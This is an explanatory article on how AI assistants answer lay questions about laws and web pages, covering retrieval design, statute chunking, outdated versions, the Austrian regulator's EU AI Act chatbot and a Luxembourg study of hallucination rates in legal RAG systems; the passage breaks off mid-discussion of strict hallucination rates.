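# AI assistants that answer questions about a law or a web page: accuracy and risks for non-expert readers

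## How an assistant answers from a passage, and how the answer can differ from it

Some AI assistants answer questions about one given text, such as a statute, a page of government guidance or the news article open in a browser. The user types a question in ordinary words, and a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast amount of writing to produce text, writes the answer. Unlike a general chatbot, such an assistant is given a *source text* and should base its answer on it. The *passage* is the part of the source text that is relevant to the question, usually a small part such as an article or subsection of a law, and sometimes a single sentence.

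People use these tools mainly because the texts are long. Few *lay readers* (people with no professional training in the subject) would work through a statute unaided. Nagarajan, Kumar and Santhiappan (2025) note in *PolicyBot* that people who want to know their rights often rely on secondhand summaries or experts. But experts are scarce. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) cite a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. The study found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems. Taranukhin and Shwartz add that a lawyer can check a citation, while a person without a lawyer may treat an assistant's answer as the best guidance available.

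The assistants come in three common forms. A chatbot for one law, such as the Austrian regulator's chatbot for the EU's AI Act, answers from a single text that its operator chose in advance. A tool like GOV.UK Chat answers from a large set of web pages, so the software must first find the right page. A browser assistant works on the page the user has open, or on a sentence they have highlighted, and nobody has prepared that page for the purpose. The form largely determines which text the model receives. If a reader highlights one subsection and asks what it means, the model may not receive the definition three pages earlier.

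### How the text reaches the model

A model writes its answer from its *context*, which is all the text the software passes to it for that answer: the operator's instructions, the question, and some or all of the source text. The simplest design includes the whole document. This became practical only recently, as context limits grew large enough to hold many statutes. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) gives the limit as about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-3 and 128,000 to 1 million for some recent models.

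The other design is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which the software first searches for relevant pieces of text and the model then writes an answer from them. PolicyBot works this way. The software extracts the text of a PDF, splits it into *chunks* where the subject seems to shift, and stores each chunk in a form that it can search by meaning. For each question, a small language model, Gemma 3n, writes five rewordings and a hypothetical answer, and the software uses them all to search. A second model ranks the results. The software then puts the best chunks into the context, with instructions for the answering model to use nothing else, quote directly where possible, and reply "not enough context" (an *abstention*) when the chunks are not enough to answer the question. The user can open the chunks beneath the answer and compare. The instructions are only text in the context,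 so the model may not follow them.

The obvious risk with retrieval is that the search misses the relevant passage. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) used 525 lay questions to compare 21 ways of dividing and indexing the German Civil Code. On average, the best method returned 47% of the sections needed for a question in its first ten results. The study tested only the search, so this figure does not measure how many answers would have been wrong, but a model that does not receive the right section has to abstain or find its answer elsewhere.

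Putting the whole document in the context avoids this problem, but models use long texts unevenly. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, and all three did worst when the evidence was near the middle of the text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents and found that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points when the supplied text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. However, *SagaScale* (2026) found that, for questions about full-length novels, supplying the entire book could easily beat retrieval if the model handled the length well, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. For one law of moderate length and a strong model, supplying the full text is probably safer, but it costs more per question and doesn't help with anything outside the document.

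Under either design, the model also draws on what it learned in training. Sometimes that knowledge disagrees with the supplied text, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls a context-memory conflict, and it is hard to predict which the model will follow. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models often kept to memorised facts when the context contradicted them. Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that coherently presented evidence in the prompt strongly influenced models. Changes in the law are a difficult case because the training data may contain the old rule many times and the new one rarely or never.

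Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, measured how this affects answers about German statutes. In one of their questions, a tenant objects by email, in February 2025, to a notice of termination. The objection needed a handwritten signature until the end of 2024, but since 1 January 2025 an email is enough. They put 115 questions of this type, each depending on a recent amendment, to two models that newer ones have since replaced. Without any statutory text, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24%. These scores are low, given that many of the questions allow only a yes or a no. In this test, the models were instructed to decline if they lacked the information; Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did. When the software retrieved the version in force on the date of the facts, both models scored between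 83% and 87%.

### Why a statute is hard to read in pieces

Paragraphs of a statute often don't make sense on their own, unlike most paragraphs of a news article. Yet *StrucChunk* (2026) describes the usual practice as splitting a law by token count, without regard to its sections.

A legal rule can depend on definitions and other rules elsewhere in the law. The German Civil Code has about 2,400 sections, and a rule in any of them that mentions a "consumer" relies on the definition in section 13, usually without referring to it. Section 437, on a buyer's remedies for defective goods, is largely a list of other sections. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026), a thesis on searching Danish and Polish law, gives the example of a rule under which the police get their costs back "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". Someone who asks who is repaid when an officer fails to complete training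 through the officer's own fault needs this rule, but only paragraph 4(1) mentions training or fault.

Omitting an exception does the most damage, because the rule still reads as complete without it. Under section 112 of the German code, a minor whom a legal representative has authorised to run a business, with the family court's approval, can make any contract that the business entails. The next sentence excepts transactions for which the representative would need the court's approval. When Prior, Milanova and Schultz had a language model choose where to split the text, it made a split between those two sentences. *LabourCrew* (2026) describes the same fault in tools that split text by length, where the chunk is on the right topic but legally incomplete. In British-style Acts, the exception may be even further from the rule, in a schedule (a kind of appendix after the numbered sections).

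Amendments and starting dates complicate matters further, and England's new rule on pets in rented homes involves both. Section 11 of the Renters' Rights Act 2025 created the rule by inserting text into the Housing Act 1988. According to the footnotes in *Pets in private rented accommodation*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, the tenant's right is now in section 16A of the 1988 Act and the definition of "pet" is in section 45. The rule took effect on 1 May 2026, months after the 2025 Act passed. Other Acts let a minister set the date, and the minister may choose different dates for different parts. Even the full text of an Act may therefore not show whether a given section has taken effect. *LexKairos* (2026) counts relying on a statute before it takes effect as the same sort of mistake as relying on one that has lapsed.

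### Faithful and correct

An answer is *faithful* if the source text supports every claim in it, and *correct* if it is true of the law or of the world. The two usually go together, but an answer can be faithful and still wrong, or correct but not fully supported by the source.

The British government's guidance for landlords, *If a tenant wants a pet to live with them*, does not cover whether a landlord may demand a higher deposit because of a pet. The landlord may not, because this would be a banned fee, as Shelter explains. If an assistant has only the government page and answers that the landlord may not, the answer is correct but not faithful, because the claim did not come from the page. A reader therefore cannot check it against the page.

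An answer can also match its passage and still be wrong because the passage is out of date. *Guide to the Renters' Rights Act* (2025) is an official page written when the Act was still a bill. It carries a notice explaining this, with links to newer guides, but a chunk from further down the page would not include the notice, so a tool could repeat that chunk accurately and still mislead the reader. Ahmed and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), found that outdated retrieved documents led a model to abandon correct answers. Stating explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models.

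An assistant can also reach a correct conclusion through faulty legal reasoning. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined correct answers to Chinese legal questions from AI agents, including ones running on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, 68% of these answers had at least one substantive legal error in the reasoning. The researchers had chosen questions that several weaker models always got wrong, so the figure would presumably be lower for easier questions. Still, anyone who scores only the final yes or no will miss these errors, and a reader may apply the faulty reasoning to the next problem.

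### Six departures from one short provision

An invented law, the Rented Homes Act, makes it easier to see how an answer can differ from the passage. Its terms deliberately differ from those of English law.

> **Section 2.** In this Act, "pet" means a mammal or bird that a tenant keeps for companionship.
>
> **Section 14.** (1) A tenant may keep a pet in the home only with the landlord's written consent. (2) The landlord must answer a written request within 21 days and must not refuse consent unreasonably.
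>
> **Schedule 3, paragraph 5.** Section 14(2) does not apply if the landlord lives in the same building.

Until 31 December 2025, the time limit in section 14(2) was 42 days.

A tenant asks what a dog will cost, and the assistant replies that the landlord may take a larger deposit. This is an *unsupported claim* because the Act, which doesn't mention deposits, neither supports nor contradicts it. It might be true under another law of the same country. A reply that the landlord's spoken consent is enough would be a *contradicted claim*, because section 14(1) requires written consent. Researchers use the word *hallucination* sometimes for one of these and sometimes for both, so a hallucination rate means little without knowing which they counted.

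An *omission* is a missing condition, exception, threshold or definition that would change the reader's conclusion. Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord can refuse a cat without a good reason, and the assistant answers, "No, a landlord must not refuse unreasonably." Section 14(2) supports this answer, but if this landlord lives downstairs, Schedule 3 removes the protection, and the tenant can't tell that from the answer. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because someone who checks each claim against section 14 will find nothing wrong. Zhou and colleagues list the omission of exceptions as a separate error type.

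An answer has the *wrong scope* when it applies a real rule to people, things or situations that the rule does not cover. An assistant makes this mistake if it tells a goldfish owner to get written consent under a rule that covers only mammals and birds. Taranukhin and Shwartz give a more serious example from American procedure. A person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the time to appeal is 30 days. An assistant could accurately cite a rule that sets 30 days, but the next paragraph of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Here the mistake might only make the person hurry, but if the two periods were reversed, it could make them miss the deadline and lose the chance to appeal.

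An assistant that gives the landlord 42 days to answer has used an *outdated version*. The old figure may come from the model's training or from an old copy of the Act. If it comes from an old copy, the answer is faithful to the text that the model received. The newest version can also be the wrong one, because the version that applies generally depends on when the events took place, with some exceptions, according to *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026). One of the German questions in *Asking For An Old Friend* concerns a blood sample that a police officer ordered in March 2017 without asking a judge. An amendment that August made such orders lawful for certain traffic offences, so an assistant that consults only the current code will wrongly say that the March order was lawful.

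The sixth departure starts with a *false premise* in the user's question. A tenant might ask, "My landlord has ignored my request for a month, so I have consent automatically. Can I collect the dog today?" Section 14(1) accepts only written consent, so an assistant that answers "yes, you can" has accepted the false premise. The tenant is unlikely to doubt that answer because it fits the question well. Refusing to give legal advice would avoid the error but leave the tenant uninformed. Taranukhin and Shwartz would have the assistant correct the premise, state what the text supports, ask for any missing fact and decline only the rest. Here, it would tell the tenant that a landlord's silence is not consent, that the 21 days have passed, and that whether the time limit applied at all depends on where the landlord lives.

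## The Austrian regulator's chatbot for the EU AI Act

The heaviest duties under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, concern "high-risk" systems. Many people who need to know whether their software is high-risk are not lawyers. In Austria, they can ask a public chatbot run by the AI Service Desk, an information office of the Austrian Regulatory Authority for Broadcasting and Telecommunications (RTR). The chatbot answers questions about the Act in German. On the office's home page, *Service Desk for Artificial Intelligence*, RTR describes the chatbot as a "simple AI-based tool" that also demonstrates how chatbots work.

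RTR has published the code, most of the prompt, the method of testing and an analysis of its own legal duties, so anyone can follow a question through nearly every step. The language model is Mistral Small 3, which the French company Mistral released in January 2025 and has since replaced. According to the technical documentation, titled *RAG Chatbot*, the model and the search software run on RTR's own server, which has a single graphics card. Questions therefore don't go to an outside AI company, which matters to an employer who types in details of its business. However, this setup limits RTR to a smaller model and a smaller context than commercial services offer.

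### From the text of the law to a ranked list

The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, drawing on the AI Act and the explanatory pages of the AI Service Desk. Staff cut both into chunks by hand with an annotation tool, and each chunk should hold a single train of thought. In the Act, this is usually an article, an annex or a recital (one of the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles and explain the law's purpose). RTR recommends chunks of 500 to 1,000 characters, or roughly 80 to 160 English words. Some provisions, including Article 3 (definitions) and Annex III (high-risk uses), are at least ten times as long, so staff divide them further by subject.

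Chunk size matters because the software represents each chunk, whatever its length, by one list of numbers. If Annex III were a single chunk, its list would represent job applications, border control and cheating in exams together, and would match a question about any one of them only weakly. Cutting by hand also makes it possible to keep a rule and its exception together, which the automatic splitting of the German Civil Code failed to do. But someone has to repeat the work whenever the law changes.

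Such a list of numbers is an *embedding*. A separate program, Snowflake's Arctic Embed 2, computes it so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers between −1 and 1. In a simplified example, RTR labels four of the columns "animal", "human", "plural" and "plant", but the numbers in a real embedding rarely have a meaning that a person could name. The program can use the surrounding words to distinguish the two senses of the German word *Bank*, a financial institution and a bench. When a user asks a question, the same program turns it into an embedding, and the software looks for the chunks with the most similar embeddings.

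To measure similarity, the software treats each list as an arrow in a space of 1,024 dimensions and computes the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. Arrows in the same direction give 1, arrows at a right angle give 0, and opposite arrows give −1.

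RTR works through an example with two dimensions: cow (0.8, 0.4), sheep (0.9, 0.2) and rose (0.2, 0.9). For cow and sheep, the dot product is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.80. The lengths are √0.80 ≈ 0.894 and √0.85 ≈ 0.922. Dividing the dot product by the product of the lengths gives a cosine similarity of 0.970, an angle of about 14 degrees (RTR prints 0.971). The same calculation gives about 0.631 for cow and rose (0.52 / 0.825) and 0.424 for sheep and rose (0.36 / 0.85). RTR's figure of 63% for cow and rose is almost exact, but it gives the same figure for sheep and rose. A chatbot that answered from that page could repeat the error.

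The chatbot shows the cosine similarity beside each source as a percentage. This measures only how close the source is in meaning to the question, but a lay reader could easily take "82%" for the chance that the answer is right. Two chunks with opposite rules on the same subject can score almost alike, and an exception in general wording can score lower than a rule that happens to mention the user's line of work.

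### What the model receives

In early tests, RTR found that searching by similarity alone could miss definitions and recitals needed to interpret a term. Staff therefore attach cross-references to each chunk, such as the recitals that belong to an article, and the software adds the linked texts whenever it selects that chunk. This works only for links that someone has recorded. Some other tools work out the links automatically from the law's structure.

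The context can hold 22,000 tokens of source text, or about 88,000 characters, a limit that RTR attributes to the model and the graphics card. The whole Act is several times longer. The context has room for roughly 90 to 175 chunks, and fewer when it also includes cross-references. Under "Relevant Sources", the software lists in black the chunks that fit. Below them, it lists in grey other chunks that were less similar to the question and were not given to the model.

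A careful reader can check the grey sources for anything the answer may have left out. But only their colour distinguishes them from the other sources, so someone who sees an article in grey under the heading "Relevant Sources" may well assume that the answer takes it into account.

The software then assembles the prompt. It starts by assigning the model the role of a "specialized AI assistant" for the Act and the task of giving precise and understandable answers "based exclusively on the provided sources". Five guidelines then instruct the model to answer only questions about the AI Act, avoid speculation, cite its sources in every answer, leave out "general phrases or legal disclaimers", and keep to a set format. The chunks come next, followed by the user's question and a reminder to use nothing else. A sample answer shows the citation style with "Art 175 EU AI Act", presumably a placeholder,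 because the Act has only 113 articles. As with PolicyBot, the model may not follow these instructions, but the citations at least give the reader something to check.

### One question about job applicants

Suppose an employer asks, "We use software to rank job applicants. Is it high-risk?" The answers below are invented to show how much a chatbot's answer depends on the chunks. They are not output from RTR's chatbot.

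Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the main provisions from the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026. Under Article 6(2), the uses listed in Annex III are high-risk, and point 4(a) of that annex covers AI systems for recruitment or selection, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence the decision. To qualify, a system must meet one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task for an assessment. But under the last sentence of Article 6(3), a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

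Article 3 of the Act takes its definition of "profiling" from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The GDPR defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Software that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job fits this definition.

So the answer is almost certainly yes, provided that the software is an AI system as the Act defines it. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* puts this question first in its checklist, because not every program that automates decisions counts as one. The employer also needs to know when its duties begin, which for uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027. But under Article 111(2), a system already on the market before that date stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes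 significantly afterwards. This may well apply here, because the employer wrote "we use". (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A full answer therefore has to draw on Articles 3, 6, 111 and 113, Annex III and a definition from another law.

Now suppose that the search finds point 4(a) but misses Article 6(3). This could easily happen, because point 4(a) mentions job applications and candidates and Article 6(3) mentions neither. The assistant answers, "Yes. Annex III lists recruitment systems as high-risk." For ranking software, this is the right conclusion, so the employer loses little. But the answer implies that every recruitment tool is high-risk. If the employer also has a program that merely converts CVs to a common format, it may wrongly conclude that this is high-risk too, when the program could qualify as a narrow procedural task. (The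 program's provider would still have to document its reasons and register the system.)

Human authors also leave out the exception. In *AI Act Chatbot*, its legal documentation for the chatbot, RTR states that Annex III systems are high-risk without mentioning Article 6(3). The omission does no harm there because the chatbot is not an Annex III system, but a tool that used that page to answer the employer would leave out the exception too.

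The damage is greater if the model receives the exception without its last sentence. It might then answer, "Probably not, if a recruiter makes the final decision. Software that only prepares an assessment is exempt under Article 6(3)(d)." This answer is plausible and cites a real provision, but its conclusion is the opposite of the correct one. The employer was probably hoping for this answer and is therefore less likely to check it. An employer that believes it will not have to prepare for the high-risk rules may also neglect its duties towards applicants. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must, among other things, assign a person to oversee the system and inform the people it helps to make decisions about.

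Even a well-designed tool could lose that sentence. In English, Article 6(3) is about 1,090 characters long and the rule on profiling starts after about 910, so a program that split the text every 1,000 characters could cut the rule in two. In Eduverse's copy, the sentence follows condition (d) without a line break, so a person or a model could read it as limiting only that condition. RTR's staff split the text by hand and can avoid this. RTR's software would also probably retrieve all of Article 6, because it has room for about a hundred chunks and the article uses the term "high-risk" repeatedly. The more likely failure is that the model receives the sentence but overlooks it.

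An assistant can also have every relevant provision, but in an old version. The European Union's AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. An assistant that used the 2024 text would answer, "Yes, and your duties have applied since 2 August 2026." The employer might stop using the software, or pay for urgent legal work, sixteen months before those duties apply.

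Old dates are easy to find in reputable sources. In April 2026, the European Commission's questions and answers still gave 2 August 2026, which was correct at the time, and noted that the Commission wanted a delay. In August, *The AI Act Explorer* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial but detailed site, still described its text as the version of 13 June 2024, even though the site's *Article 6* gives the new dates.

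Adding the Omnibus to the source text would not fully solve this. Its first recital describes the Act as it stood before the change, with all rules applying by 2 August 2027, so a chunk containing only this recital would supply another wrong date. After the recitals, the Omnibus consists mostly of instructions to replace or add points and paragraphs, which mean little without the text they amend. A consolidated version of the Act is safer, provided the operator also deletes the old chunks.

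The Omnibus also changed the content of some duties. RTR's published prompt includes a sample question about how to implement "AI competency" in a company. The old Article 4 required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The new Article 4 requires them to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but not to guarantee any specific level for any individual. An assistant that relies on the old text would overstate the duty. RTR's home page mentioned the amendment by August 2026, but the chatbot's documentation refers only to the text of the AI Act and gives no version or date.

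### How RTR checks the answers

RTR tests the chatbot with a pool of questions, each with its relevant sources and a reference answer. The company that helped to develop the chatbot knew only half of the questions, so the other half can reveal whether it also works on questions for which nobody tuned it. For each question, the test compares the sources that the search found with those in the pool. Separately, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compares the chatbot's answer with the reference answer and assigns it to one of four classes:

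1. The two answers contain the same information and reach the same legal conclusions.
2. The conclusions are the same, but one answer deals with more legal aspects, without a contradiction.
3. The conclusions are the same, but the additional aspects may create a contradiction.
4. The conclusions contradict each other.

Testing the search separately is sensible because it shows whether an error came from the search or the model. The four classes are less suitable for catching omissions. RTR calls class 2 an "excessive answer", which implies that the chatbot wrote too much, but the instructions to GPT-4o do not specify which of the two answers must be longer. A chatbot answer that left out Article 6(3) and still concluded "high-risk" could therefore be put in the same class as one that added a helpful detail. GPT-4o is also given only the two answers, not the source text, so it cannot check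 whether an additional claim is supported. That would require comparing each claim in the answer with the law.

RTR has published the grading instructions and the questions that the developer knew. Its documentation gives no scores, so the public doesn't know how reliable the chatbot is.

### Disclaimers and other laws

RTR has a good reason to ban legal disclaimers in the chatbot's answers. People learn to skip a warning that appears under every answer, and it doesn't help them judge any particular one. RTR also warns users elsewhere, in an interface notice that the responses are AI-generated and in legal documentation that describes them as "initial assistance" without legal consequences.

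However, someone who receives the answer in a forwarded email will see neither. This is more serious for a regulator than for most companies. ALAIT's *Dossier 4* (2024), from an Austrian project on trust in AI, notes that citizens tend to regard information from public authorities as reliable. It lists unlawful behaviour and the loss of legal rights among the possible consequences of errors.

The model may apply the ban on general phrases too widely, which is probably a bigger problem. An employer can do without the disclaimer "This is not legal advice", but "This depends on whether your software profiles applicants" states a condition in the law, and a small model told to be precise and avoid general phrases might drop that too. The grading also encourages such omissions, because GPT-4o marks each answer's style as good or bad, and a reference to "further discussions and assistance" counts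 as bad style.

The European Commission handles uncertainty better in one of its own prepared answers, where it explains what is uncertain and why. It says that an AI agent will "typically" be an AI system, and that it is difficult to be more precise because the law does not define "AI agent".

An answer also gets a lower style mark if it mentions the GDPR or any law other than the AI Act. This penalty has some merit too, because the GDPR is not part of the chatbot's source text. Anything the model wrote about it would come largely from training, and the user could not check it against the listed sources. A tool with a narrow subject is also easier to test.

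But the employer with the ranking software also needs to know about the GDPR. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling and, more importantly, the GDPR already applies. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. If the software rejects low-ranked applicants and no human reviews the result, the employer may be breaking that rule today. An answer that gives only the date of 2 December 2027 is correct and faithful to the AI Act, but the employer could easily conclude that there is nothing to do until then.

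The chatbot could prevent this by adding one sentence to say that data protection law also applies and that it does not cover that law. It would not need other sources, because Article 2(7) of the AI Act confirms that EU data protection law continues to apply. Under RTR's grading instructions, though, that sentence would count against the answer's style.

### What the Act requires of the chatbot itself

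In its legal documentation, RTR concludes that its own chatbot is an AI system under the AI Act. It considers itself both the provider, because it offers the chatbot under its own name, and the deployer, because it uses it. The Act generally exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those subject to the transparency duties in Article 50. Because the chatbot is neither prohibited nor high-risk, RTR's main remaining duties are transparency and staff AI literacy.

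Article 50(1) requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. RTR considers it obvious here, because the page calls the tool a chatbot and the answer appears line by line.

Article 50(2) requires AI-generated text to carry a machine-readable mark identifying it as such. RTR displays a visible notice but wrote that it could not yet provide this mark. It judged that a technical watermark would take disproportionate effort and planned to reconsider before the duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Omnibus gave systems placed on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply, while newer ones had to comply at once. That extension has now ended. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cobalt, mentions Commission guidelines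 and a voluntary code of practice on marking that could help providers comply.

RTR's reading of Article 50(4) is more debatable. Under this provision, deployers must disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. RTR concludes that the duty does not apply because the chatbot's answers are not published and contain no information of public interest. The first reason is plausible, since each answer goes to one user, but the second is hard to accept because a regulator's explanation of a law that affects thousands of businesses seems clearly of public interest.

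This makes little practical difference to the user, who already sees a notice. None of these duties requires the answers to be correct. The Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, but a chatbot that helps people find out whether their system is high-risk is not itself classed as high-risk.

### Other tools for questions about the Act

The European Commission runs its own AI Act Service Desk, with prepared questions and answers, a checklist and a browsable copy of the Act. Prepared answers cannot respond to the details of an employer's case, but the Commission can check each one before publishing it. The employer would probably benefit most from official examples of borderline recruitment tools. Article 6(5) required the Commission to provide guidelines with such examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft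 that summer, open for comments until 23 July.

*Let's have a Chat with the EU AI Act* (Kővári, Ghafourian and colleagues, 2025) presents another chatbot for the Act that also uses RAG. Its audience is more specialised, as it helps AI developers assess their own compliance with the Act and related standards. In August 2026, the unofficial site with the AI Act Explorer announced a chatbot as "coming soon".

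The German consultancy regenold organised an independent comparison of several such tools for May and June 2026, according to an announcement marco_virgolin shared in *AI agents for regulatory use cases*. Anyone could enter a system for free. The organisers planned to score the correctness of its answers, the accuracy of its references, conciseness, tone and speed, in both single questions and simulated conversations. Unlike RTR's four classes, this design would separate a correct answer with a wrong citation from a wrong answer. Contestants who disliked their results could ask regenold to anonymise their entry, so the named results might look better than the field as a whole.

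The announcement also includes a finding from a March 2026 regenold report that even the best systems with web search gave a factually wrong answer or cited the wrong provision about one time in three. Regenold sells advice on AI governance and uses the figure to argue that companies need purpose-built systems. The figure may be accurate, but it combines two kinds of error and does not show how often a lay reader would come away with a wrong answer. The announcement does not name the models tested, which are probably no longer the best available.

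## The GDPR and a civil code: eight systems tested claim by claim

RTR has published no scores for its chatbot, but researchers at the University of Luxembourg have tested similar tools. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) used software to split eight RAG systems' answers about the GDPR and a civil code into single claims and check each one. For one of the two laws, the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim ranged from 8.3% for the best system to 48.3% for the worst. Both numbers depend heavily on what the software counts as a hallucination, and a different system did best on a second set of questions.

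### How the test worked

The source texts were the GDPR in English and Luxembourg's civil code in French. The software cut both laws into chunks of 600 tokens without regard to where an article begins or ends, and each chunk overlapped the next by 120 tokens. Each system combined one of two search methods, BM25 or E5, with one of four models. BM25 is a keyword search that ranks chunks by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. E5 compares embeddings, as RTR's software does. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, all since replaced by newer models.

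The questions came from ClaimRAG-LAW, a benchmark that the same team had published in May (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*). The team used GPT-4 to write 369 questions with answers from passages of the two laws. An independent legal expert then spent 55 hours checking the material, which left 317 questions, 149 on the GDPR and 168 on the civil code. GPT-4's answers served as the reference answers. Because GPT-4 was also tested, it may have had an advantage, as the researchers acknowledge.

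For the August study, the team analysed the existing answers to these questions more closely, without running the systems again. It also added 142 questions drafted by hand by a legal expert, half on each law, and tested six of the eight systems on them, leaving out the two with Mixtral.

### From claims to answers

A claim in this study is a minimal statement that someone can check on its own. A program called RefChecker, which itself relies on a language model, extracts the claims from an answer and labels each as supported, unsupported or contradicted. Das and colleagues report two rates:

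claim-level rate = hallucinated claims / all claims

answer-level rate = answers with at least one hallucinated claim / all answers

The two can be far apart. When GPT-5 answered questions about the GDPR using BM25, only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, yet 20.1% of its answers contained at least one. The reason is length, since these answers made 17.9 claims on average. If each claim fails independently with probability *p*, an answer with *n* claims is free of errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The expected share of flawed answers is therefore

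1 − (1 − 0.015)^17.9 ≈ 0.24

The observed share is a little lower, partly because errors often occur together in the same answer. Of the 30 flawed answers, 15 had one bad claim and the other 15 had two to five.

GPT-4 with E5 had the same answer-level error rate on the GDPR as GPT-5 (20.1%), but its claim-level error rate was twice as high (3.0%) because its answers were much shorter, averaging 6.9 claims. GPT-5 is the better choice here for someone who needs only one fact from an answer, since each of its claims is more likely to be correct. Someone who will act on everything in the answer faces about the same risk of at least one error with either system, but gets more information from GPT-5.

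Hallucinated claims can cluster much more strongly. With BM25, Mixtral's answers about the civil code averaged 6.4 claims, and 16.4% of all claims were hallucinated. If the errors had been independent, about 68% of the answers would have contained at least one, but the study observed 41.1%. Of the 168 answers, 27 had three or more hallucinated claims.

The table gives both rates in per cent. The last two columns show answer-level rates for the questions that the expert wrote.

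| System | GDPR, claims | GDPR, answers | Civil code, claims | Civil code, answers | Expert's GDPR questions | Expert's civil-code questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 29.5 | 17.9 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 3.4 | 20.1 | 16.4 | 41.1 | – | – |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9 | 30.9 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 22.5 | 33.8 |
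| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 | 48.3 | 11.2 | 32.1 | 25.4 | 33.8 |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7 | 21.5 | 4.7 | 13.7 | – | – |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 4.9 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |

Across all eight systems and both laws, about 61% of the flawed benchmark answers had exactly one bad claim. Such an answer is better than one that is wrong throughout, but its error is harder to notice. A lay reader who checks two or three of its claims will probably find them sound and trust the rest. Severe failures were rare, though GPT-5 with E5 produced one answer with eight bad claims and another with nine.

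### The expert's questions

GPT-5 with BM25 looks like the safest system on the benchmark, but its answer-level rate rose from 8.3% to 33.8% on the expert's civil-code questions, the same rate as the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B with E5. GPT-4 with E5 had the lowest rate on both laws. Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends carry over to the new questions. This is fair for Llama's poor results, but I would not extend it to the choice between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between the two search methods.

 

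On the benchmark, BM25 had the lower answer-level rate in four of eight comparisons and E5 in the other four. On the expert's questions, E5 had the lower rate with all three models on both laws. A likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 wrote the benchmark questions from the passages and reused the law's own words, which makes keyword search easy. In the May results for GPT-5, BM25 found chunks covering 86% of the claims in the GDPR reference answers, against 65% for E5. People who don't know the law's vocabulary can't supply those matching words, so ClaimRAG-LAW probably overstates how well BM25 would work for the public.

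### Unsupported, contradicted or merely missing from the answer key

Das and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if it is unsupported or contradicted. They also report "strict" rates, which count only contradicted claims, because they consider those errors more serious. For GPT-5 with E5 on the GDPR, the claim-level rate was 5.6% and the strict rate was 1.5%, from which they conclude that most of the hallucinated claims were unsupported rather than contradicted.

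By these definitions, the strict rate cannot exceed the broader rate, because every contradicted claim counts toward both. Yet the reported strict rate is higher in five of the 16 answer-level results on the benchmark and in five of the 12 on the expert's questions. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, 16.6% of answers reportedly contained a contradicted claim, but only 8.3% contained a hallucinated claim of any kind.

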